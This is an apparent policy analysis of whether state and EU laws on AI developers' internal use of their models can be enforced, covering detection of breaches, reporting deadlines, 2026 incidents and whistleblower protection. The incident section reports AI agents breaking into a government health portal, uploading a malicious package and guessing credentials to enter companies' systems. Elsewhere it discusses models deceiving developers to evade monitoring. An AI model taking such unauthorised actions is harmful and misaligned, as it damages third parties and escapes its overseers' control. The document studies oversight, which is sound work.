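# Can Rules on AI Developers' Internal Use of Their Own Models Be Enforced?

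## What rules on internal AI use require, and the steps of enforcing them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They also use these models themselves, including versions that no outsider can use. Most AI regulation applies once a company releases a product. Since 2025, however, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that also cover how developers use their models internally, and European Union law may do so too. Officials who enforce these laws have to police conduct that customers, competitors and independent researchers cannot see.

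Internal use means a developer's use of its own AI model inside the company without making it available to outsiders. Much of the literature calls this internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development because a model in internal use already performs tasks and produces value for its developer.

Software engineering is the most familiar case. An engineer asks an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps) to fix a bug, and the agent reads the company's private code, writes a change and tests it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code, though his statement is the only source for that figure. The other case is research, where a model helps build its successor by designing an experiment, writing the code for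 it, starting a training run and analysing the results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a target of March 2028 for "a true automated AI researcher".

A model used inside the company often has fewer restrictions than the same model on sale. As Kwon and Casper describe, developers use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may give a model permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. When a company sells a model, outsiders learn about it from user complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' analysis. None of these sources exist for a model that stays inside, so the public and the government learn only what the company chooses to tell them or what a law requires it to tell.

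### Five duties under California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since followed its wording closely. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning developers of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations whose corporate group had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

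*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, contains five duties that relate to internal use.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics listed in the Act, including the risk from internal use and, as part of that, the risk that a model circumvents the mechanisms meant to oversee it. The company decides what to say on each topic, so two developers can lawfully commit to very different precautions. But a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law. It may revise the framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

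The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The developer must then carry out the review it describes. The Act does not define "extensively". California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some definitions every year, but only those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

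The third duty is to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The office does not receive the underlying test results. On a narrow reading of "any assessment", a developer that assessed nothing in a quarter has nothing to summarise, though it might then be in breach of its framework. The office already runs a portal for these filings, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

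Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The definition has four branches. Three require harm that has already happened:

- death or bodily injury that results from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), or from their alteration or theft;
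- death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.

The fourth branch does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This is probably the most important branch for internal use, and the developer has to use a good deal of judgement to apply it.

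Finally, a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such statements about its compliance with its framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

Late changes to the bill weakened three of these duties. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators replaced public disclosure of risk assessments of internal models with confidential summaries, narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and added the good-faith exemption. The penalty clause, which sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, covers only large developers, even though the duties to report incidents and to make no false statement about catastrophic risk apply to every developer of a frontier model, whatever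 its revenue.

### The other laws

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. The final texts, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeat California's list of framework topics almost word for word and, like California's law, do not define "extensively".

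The EU AI Act sets general obligations, and a Code of Practice describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has declined to sign and must show compliance by other means (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026).

| Law | Internal use in the safety framework | Regular reporting on internal use | Deadline for incident reports | Source |
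|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Must cover risk from internal use and review before "extensive" internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same topics, described "in detail" | Summary every three months, or on another schedule the state office agrees to | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | New York State Senate |
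| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027; framework and yearly outside audit from January 2028 | Same topics as California | Summary every three months, or on another schedule, apparently with the state agency's agreement | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, with enforcement planned from August 2026 | Risk assessment across the model's whole life; coverage of models never released is untested | Mainly the high-level framework document | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Kwon and Casper; Kodama and Chen |

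The reporting deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start once the developer knows enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a company to delay its report by prolonging its own inquiry.

The EU rules are broader in other respects. CSIS, a Washington research institute, compared nine state, European and voluntary schemes in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that no current US state law covers as many models or risks as the European rules, or defines harm as broadly. For instance, the European rules require reports of serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure, whereas SB 53 mostly requires reports only after death or injury.

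### From a breach to a penalty

For any of these duties to change what a company does, several things must happen in order. The rule must cover the firm and the conduct. An official must receive some sign of a breach, then obtain evidence and prove the breach. A sanction must follow, and other developers must take notice.

To see what each step involves, suppose that a large frontier developer in California writes in its framework that a safety team will review every new coding agent before the agent gets permission to start training runs. A research group with a deadline grants the permission without the review, and nothing goes wrong.

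The official must first establish that the rule covers both the company and its conduct. The company must pass the thresholds for computing power and revenue, and a private company may publish neither figure. The framework's wording, "every new coding agent", clearly covers the conduct in this case. If the company had promised a review only before "extensive" internal use, its lawyers could argue that one research group's agent did not count.

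Next, the enforcer has to learn of the breach. The company has no critical safety incident to report, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. Its next internal-use summary will cover the assessments it made, but a skipped review may leave no assessment to mention. Unless an employee speaks up, the breach may well stay unknown.

If an employee does write to the attorney general, the attorney general has to establish when the agent received its permission and what review took place. The records that would show this are on the company's own systems. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers submit, but any power to enter a developer's premises or demand its files has to come from other law.

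Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and would have to prove in court that the framework required this review and that the review did not happen. A loosely worded framework makes both harder to prove. If the company had also said publicly that it followed its framework, the state could add a claim for a false statement, and the company could respond that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

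A court that finds a violation sets the penalty by the violation's severity, up to the $1 million limit, so the penalty for skipping a review may be well below the limit if nobody was harmed. Deterrence then depends on whether other developers hear of the case and expect the same treatment. They are more likely to learn of it from a public lawsuit than from the state's annual incident reports, which are due from January 2027 and will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

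If any one of these steps fails, the rule fails, however strong the others are. Moderate weakness at every step can also leave most breaches unpunished. If each of the five steps up to the sanction succeeded four times in five, independently of the rest, about one breach in three would end in a penalty (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). In practice, the steps are not independent. An employee who brings documents supplies both the signal and much of the evidence, while a register of developers helps with coverage but not with proof.

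### Three gaps, and what has narrowed since January 2026

Kwon and Casper looked for weak points of this kind in the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They worked from the legal texts when there was hardly any enforcement to study, so their findings concern what the rules permit, not what developers have done. They identified three gaps.

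One problem is that the rules' scope is unclear. A model that writes training code for its successor is both doing useful work for the company and taking part in research, so it is hard to classify under laws that separate research from deployment. The federal bill is the clearest example. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. In the state laws, the unclear term is "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results.

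This gap has narrowed for firms but hardly at all for uses. From January 2027, New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and will publish a list of those that have filed. Kwon and Casper had already attributed this register to the RAISE Act, and the March signature made it final. The earlier Senate version of Illinois's bill contained a similar requirement. California has no register. The meaning of "extensively" remains unsettled in all three states, although New York's new office could define it under its general power to make rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still lists which companies to cover, and how detailed their frameworks should be, among the decisions California faces in putting SB 53 into practice.

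The next gap Kwon and Casper identify is that developers may assess a system only once, though it keeps changing. A company has reason to keep each version of a model it sells stable for customers, but its staff can retrain an internal model on private code, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants from one week to the next. In Kwon and Casper's example, a developer assesses a system in January and modifies it daily through February. By March the system may be substantially more capable, but if the developer judged each change immaterial, it did not have to disclose anything new. The EU Code requires reassessment after material changes rather than on fixed dates, but there too the developer decides which changes are material. The new state laws do little to close this gap. New York and Illinois kept the three-month interval, and the annual audit in Illinois can find a missed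 reassessment only afterwards.

The last gap is that only the developer holds the information. Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator needs facts about a system's training, capabilities and uses to establish that the law covers it, but often cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. The summaries help a little because regulators receive them without having to ask. However, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains an independent way to check them, even though Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach of one of these laws as "trust but verify".

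Illinois has gone furthest towards closing this gap. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit covers the section of the Act that contains both the framework and the internal-use summaries, so for the first time an outsider will be required by law to compare what a developer wrote about internal use with what it did. The state itself will receive a redacted report.

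## Which breaches can be seen from outside the company

An official can act on a breach only after somebody notices it, so the breach has to leave a trace, meaning anything that someone other than the person responsible could find. Breaches of internal-use rules, the legal duties that apply to internal use, vary greatly in the traces they leave. Anyone can see that a required document is missing from a company's website, but the skipped review of a coding agent, in the example above, leaves at most a gap in the company's own files.

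### Five kinds of trace

The easiest breaches to detect are those visible on a company's website. If a large frontier developer hasn't published a frontier AI framework there, a journalist or competitor can confirm this in minutes. Anyone who keeps copies of the frameworks can also spot a new version that lacks the required justification. But if a company departs from its framework without changing the text, outsiders can't tell from the website.

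Some breaches are visible only to the regulator. If a company does not send an internal-use summary on time, California's Office of Emergency Services can notice the next day, provided it knows that the Act covers the company and which schedule the company chose. The public cannot check whether a summary was sent, because the Act exempts the summaries from California's public records law. Only the attorney general can sue, and the office may not have the power to share the summaries with other state agencies. According to the copy of the Act in AGORA, the clause that lets the office share incident reports and employees' reports does not mention internal-use summaries, and the Act leaves unclear whether the office has other powers to share them.

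If an agent gets into someone else's computer system, the system's owner may notice, and it has its own records and reasons to investigate. SB 53 also allows any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, although California's Office of Emergency Services is required to review only the reports that developers send. An intrusion is not automatically a breach of SB 53, but it may point to one, for instance if the developer had promised in its framework to keep such agents off the internet.

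Other breaches leave records only inside the company. If a company skips a review, its systems may show when the agent received its permission, but the review folder will be empty. SB 53 does little to ensure that even these records are kept. It expressly requires developers to retain only the unredacted text of documents they publish with redactions, which they must keep for five years. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the Act's accountability "vague", its second-lowest rating, partly because the Act requires neither independent audits nor traceability.

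A careless review is even harder to detect. If a reviewer spends twenty minutes on a long test report and signs the form, the file may look the same as it would after a week's work. Only the reviewer and perhaps a few colleagues know how long the review took, and they may disagree about whether it was careless.

The table below lists SB 53's five duties in this order. The framework duty appears twice because publishing a framework and following it leave very different evidence.

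| Trace | SB 53 duty | Example of a breach | Who could notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publish a framework | No framework on the website | Anyone | The same day |
| Visible to the regulator | Send internal-use summaries | No summary arrives | Office of Emergency Services | The day after the due date |
| Visible to a third party | Report critical safety incidents | An agent causes serious harm through another organisation's system and the developer stays silent | The system's owner or a testing contractor | Within hours if the owner's monitoring works, otherwise months or never |
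| Recorded only inside | Review before "extensive" internal use | A team skips the review | Employees, or an investigator with access to the files | No set time |
| Recorded only inside | Make no false or misleading statements | The company claims that every agent passed its review when one did not | Anyone can read the claim, but only people with access to the records can tell that it is false | No set time |
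| Barely recorded | Follow the framework | A reviewer signs without reading the evidence | The reviewer and close colleagues | Possibly never |

Incident reporting could also be placed lower in the table. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the only records may be inside the company. And because the reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the deception, a developer can avoid having to report by not looking for it.

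Detailed public statements are more useful to an investigator than to the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on the company's review process before internal deployment and an appendix on how it monitors internal use. An investigator with access to the company's files could check these descriptions, but an ordinary reader has to trust them.

### Wording that leaves nothing to detect

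An official who obtained the company's files could prove a breach that left no trace outside the company. Vague wording in a rule is a different problem, because the company's conduct may not count as a breach at all.

Suppose sixty researchers use an unreleased model every day for a month without anyone first reviewing the risk assessments. The company interprets "extensively" in SB 53 as use by most of its staff, so it says the review was not yet due. Even with all the company's logs, an official could be unable to show a breach, because the dispute is about what the word means. A court could settle the meaning, but only if the attorney general brought a case. Kwon and Casper add that a company may move gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it every day, with no clear moment of deployment. It would then also be unclear when the review was due.

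The developer also sets its own test for when a model has been "substantially modified" enough to require a new transparency report. Developers publish these reports when they make a model available to third parties. If a model never leaves the company, even a very large change to it triggers no report, and the state has to wait for the next internal-use summary.

A developer could remove the vagueness by defining "extensively" in its framework, but a precise promise is easier to break, and breaking it can bring a fine. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that nothing in the Act stops a company from declaring, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks, and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy.

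There is a case for leaving the word "extensively" open. Companies could stay just below a fixed threshold, and one written in 2025 might make little sense two years later. But when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the Act's definitions of who is covered, it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify them, and the Act has no similar requirement for "extensively".

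### One duty redrafted

An obvious repair would be to replace "extensively" with a number and require a notice each time a model passes it. That would settle the meaning but leave the state no better informed, because an official who does not know that a model has passed the threshold will not miss the notice. The filing has to fall due on a fixed date, whatever happens inside the company. A redraft might read:

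> On the first working day of each month, a large frontier developer shall file a list of every frontier model that, during the previous month, more than 100 employees could use, or that could start a training run or change the company's code without a person approving each action. For each model, the list shall give the date this access began, the date of the risk review and the reviewer's name. A developer with no such model shall file a statement saying so.

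Under this wording, the company is in a difficult position if its research group skipped the review. If it lists the agent without a review date, it reveals the breach to the regulator within about a month. If it leaves the agent off the list or invents a date, it has filed a false document, which is easier to prove than a failure to act "extensively" enough. If it files nothing, the office will notice the next day. The EU Code of Practice offers a partial precedent for using permissions as the trigger. Kwon and Casper note that it names access to additional tools among the events that can require a developer to update its report on a model.

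The redraft has several drawbacks. The number 100 is arbitrary, and a company could avoid the rule by giving access to only 99 people or by having an employee approve an agent's actions in bulk. The rule would also cover harmless tools. A developer that keeps fifty variants of a model in use would file 600 entries a year, which the state office would have to read. The lists would reveal which unreleased models exist and what they are allowed to do, so a thief or a rival would want them.

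The redraft also wouldn't do much about carelessness. A name and a date are enough to satisfy it, and a team facing a monthly deadline may hurry its reviews to fill in the form. A company willing to lie could still do so until someone obtained its records. The redraft would help only with skipped reviews, but it would help substantially, because a company could no longer hide a skipped review by saying nothing.

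### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

Three groups of incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long it takes to discover a failure after it has left a trace outside the company.

The best-documented breach began on 19 June. An experimental OpenAI model, which the company never intended to release, was researching public spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When it could not find the figure, it got into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later events, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs that began after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On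 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Agency staff found the message almost 36 hours later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

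OpenAI apologised for its handling of the case in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). OpenAI had said in its September email that a review found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its later statement, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. The two passages may refer to different credentials. Even so, Australia depended on OpenAI for its first description of an intrusion into its own system.

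Anthropic's cases came from cybersecurity tests that it ran with Irregular, a company that builds such tests. The Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It found the incidents the next day, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

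One outsider, the public Python software registry PyPI, did react at the time. Its security systems removed a malicious package about an hour after a Claude model uploaded it, but 15 systems had already run it. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the removal led anyone to the company.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator. The company's first search had missed the relevant transcripts, as it explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

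Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular. Google says it detected the incidents in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July, as Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, so it is unclear whether Google or Irregular noticed first. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had seen no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google had made sure that the three companies knew, but the date they found out is not public.

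The table counts days from the incident. The ranges reflect cases where the company gave only a month.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Days until noticed | Days until the affected organisation was notified | Days until public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI | At most 54 | 83 | 97 | Information Age; Cyprus Mail |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three, April | Anthropic | 85 to 114 | 88 to 117, for those it could reach | 91 to 120 | Anthropic |
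| Anthropic's fourth, January | Anthropic | 182 to 242 | Date not given | 221 to 251 | Anthropic |
| Gemini tests, May | Google or Irregular | 31 to 91 | Date not given | 110 to 140 | The Brussels Times; Constantin |

These delays mostly reflect how long it took before someone had a reason to look. The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI and Anthropic to search their records. Anthropic's findings then reached Irregular, which alerted the other developers a few days later. Without that conspicuous attack in July, the other incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer. Detection may be faster in future. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare intrusion and alerted staff for urgent review, though the only evidence so far is the company's word.

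In the Medicare case, OpenAI also took at least 29 days to tell Australia what it already knew. That is nearly twice the 15 days that SB 53 allows, but OpenAI probably missed no deadline under the Act, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below the Act's threshold for catastrophe, and the published accounts do not describe the model as deceiving OpenAI. In all these cases, the affected organisations probably depended on the developer's willingness to tell them, or on laws other than SB 53.

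### What the incidents leave out

Every one of these incidents affected someone outside the company, which is why there was a victim to notify and a story to report. They don't show how many breaches stayed inside. The public record would look the same whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had together skipped no internal reviews in the first half of 2026 or four hundred.

Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is useful evidence about intrusions into other people's systems, but such a search would not find a research group that gave an agent new permissions without a review, because that can happen without the agent ever accessing the internet.

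The incidents also happened during training and testing, which a lawyer could argue is development rather than internal use. The incidents are better evidence of how quickly developers detect failures than of how often developers break internal-use rules.

After Anthropic's July disclosure, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, said he suspected that other major developers had had similar incidents without disclosing them, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says Its AI Models Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*. Google confirmed such an incident seven weeks later, but that case also involved outside systems and a contractor, so several people outside Google already knew about it.

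### Does enforcement depend on the press, tips and suspicion?

ARI's main criticism of SB 53 is that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI argues that California will have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General".

This claim is too strong for duties to publish or file documents. An official can see without a tip that a developer's website has no framework, and the Office of Emergency Services can track when summaries are due. ARI's list also omits the sources that mattered most in 2026, which were developers' searches of their own records and a contractor's alerts to its clients. The press did force disclosure of the Google case. No incident described above is reported to have been discovered through an employee's tip or by an attorney general.

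However, ARI is close to right about skipped and careless reviews. The intrusions that developers disclosed in 2026 had affected other organisations, which might have discovered them anyway. A company that skips a review has no victim to notify and little reason to disclose it. Illinois's yearly audit is the kind of check ARI wanted, but California has no equivalent.

ARI warns that California may enforce the Act only in "fairly egregious cases". The 2026 incidents suggest that the seriousness of a breach may matter less than whether it affected someone outside the company. After an agent read files on a government statistics portal, a prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive. But a developer could run its most capable model for a year without the review it had promised and give nobody outside a reason to ask about it.

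## Relying on employees to report breaches

Employees may know about breaches that nobody outside the company can see. When a research group lets a coding agent start training runs without the review the company had promised in its framework, the engineer who granted the permission knows, and a few colleagues may too. For the attorney general to learn of the breach, one of them has to realise that the framework required a review, report the breach without losing their job, and convince an official who has never seen the company's systems. The official then needs the legal power and technical skill to act.

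### The dispute over OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity. After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the promise unless it bound both sides.

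In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

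SB 53 partly addresses both complaints. It now bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, to the authorities. But the Act does not expressly protect statements to the public, so a company could probably bar departing staff from speaking publicly without breaching it, as long as they remained free to approach officials.

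### Whom SB 53 protects

The Act gives its fullest protection to a "covered employee", which the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear how many people this includes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could cover only the part of a safety team that handles catastrophic risk.

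The Labor Code's definition covers "an employee" and does not extend that word to contractors or advisers, though secondary accounts disagree about contractors. California's general whistleblower rule, section 1102.5, is also limited to employees. The Institute notes that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could still argue in court that they are an employee. Leaving out contractors matters because developers often hire outsiders to test their models. One example is Irregular, a testing firm whose alerts to its clients helped uncover this year's incidents. SB 53 would not protect its staff if they reported a client to the state.

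The Act protects disclosures that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and disclosures that the developer has broken one of the Act's duties, for instance by departing from the developer's own framework. Any employee may report a breach, because SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 in place. In either case the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true, so an employee who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is still protected.

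| Who reports | Protected when reporting a breach of SB 53? | Protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Yes | Yes |
| Any other employee | Yes, under section 1102.5 | No |
| Contractor | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | No, unless a court treats them as a covered employee |

Critics have focused on reports of danger. Sayidali and colleagues object that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only when the risk reaches the Act's high threshold of casualties or damage. The Institute adds that a cyberattack directed by a human does not count, however large. These limits could well discourage someone who is worried about a model but cannot say how many people it might kill. They matter much less to an engineer who knows of a skipped review, because she needs reasonable cause to believe that the framework required the review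 and that nobody carried it out, and does not have to estimate deaths.

But she may not realise she can report it. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights under the Act, either through a workplace notice or in writing once a year, but an engineer in a research group may not be a covered employee. She may also be unsure whether the Act's main duties apply to her employer. In January 2026 the Institute counted OpenAI as the only developer publicly known to meet both the computing power and revenue thresholds.

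### Where a report goes

California law requires a large frontier developer to provide an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in the report.

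Anonymity may not last long. If five people knew that an agent had received its permission early, a manager can guess which of them wrote the report, and the Institute notes that the Act does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the author. The Act also does not explain what makes the process "reasonable", so a company could put its own lawyers in charge of it. Good faith is enough for an employee to use the channel, but the Act protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the Act if the company punished them.

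Employees can go directly to the attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority without trying the internal channel first. Under section 1102.5, they can report a breach to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services. But as the Institute points out, SB 53 does not require these outside channels to offer anonymity or confidentiality.

The state's options depend on what the employee reports. If the engineer reports a skipped review, the attorney general can sue for a penalty. But the Institute finds that if a safety researcher reports a grave danger that breaks no rule, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make the company change its behaviour.

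Investigators also have to believe the engineer. With a dated record of when the agent received its permission, they would know which files to demand. An account from memory might only start an argument about what the framework meant. SB 53 protects the disclosure of "information" but has no provision on whether an employee may copy company documents to support it. The Institute urges the state to build its own expertise, because an official who cannot interpret the record will struggle to judge the report.

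From January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on disclosures from covered employees. The report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about the disclosures that the attorney general has reviewed. It will not cover breaches reported only inside a company, and the Act does not require it to include those reported by other employees under section 1102.5. A low figure could therefore mean that developers rarely break the rules, that employees rarely report breaches or that the attorney general reviews few of the disclosures.

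### If the company retaliates

Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, and an employee in such a dispute will often struggle to prove the company's motive.

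SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for employees who report under it. The employee has to show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. The rule probably would not have helped the OpenAI executive, because her concerns, as reported, involved neither a catastrophic risk nor a breach of the Act.

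A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues. When deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins may recover legal fees.

The fine for retaliation is small. SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million does not apply to it, and the Institute puts the maximum under the Labor Code at $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat, but commentators disagree about whether she could win damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages, while the Institute expects that a whistleblower who sued would be entitled to damages. The new section provides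 only for legal fees and court orders, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, so any damages would have to come from those.

### Protection outside California

According to the Institute's comparison, New York already protects contractors, as well as people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, a contractor in New York who learns of a breach may therefore be better protected than one in California.

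In November 2025, the European Commission opened a channel for anonymous reports to its AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models. But the EU's whistleblower directive did not cover reports of AI Act breaches as such until 2 August 2026. Before then, someone who reported a breach could rely on the directive only if the report also fell under another area of law that it covered, such as product safety or data protection. The directive protects employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute considers the protection of relatives important for the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

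The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would not have to show that the danger could be catastrophic. The bill-tracking site Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists reinstatement and double back pay among the bill's remedies.

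Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally has to pass. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the defence bill's future was also uncertain by mid-November.

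Another federal proposal could weaken the protection employees already have. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that a draft House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If Congress removed the state duties without adding equivalent federal ones, an employee who reported a skipped review would no longer be reporting a breach of law.

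### Rewards for reporting

Much of the evidence on whether employees speak up comes from studies of corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 per cent, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator (7 per cent). Of the employees whose names were known, 82 per cent said they had been dismissed, had left under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

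The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how often employees stay silent. Fraud also leaves more traces outside the company than a skipped review does, since investors lose money and journalists can read the accounts. Internal-use breaches may therefore come to light less often than fraud, and employees would probably expose a larger share of those that do.

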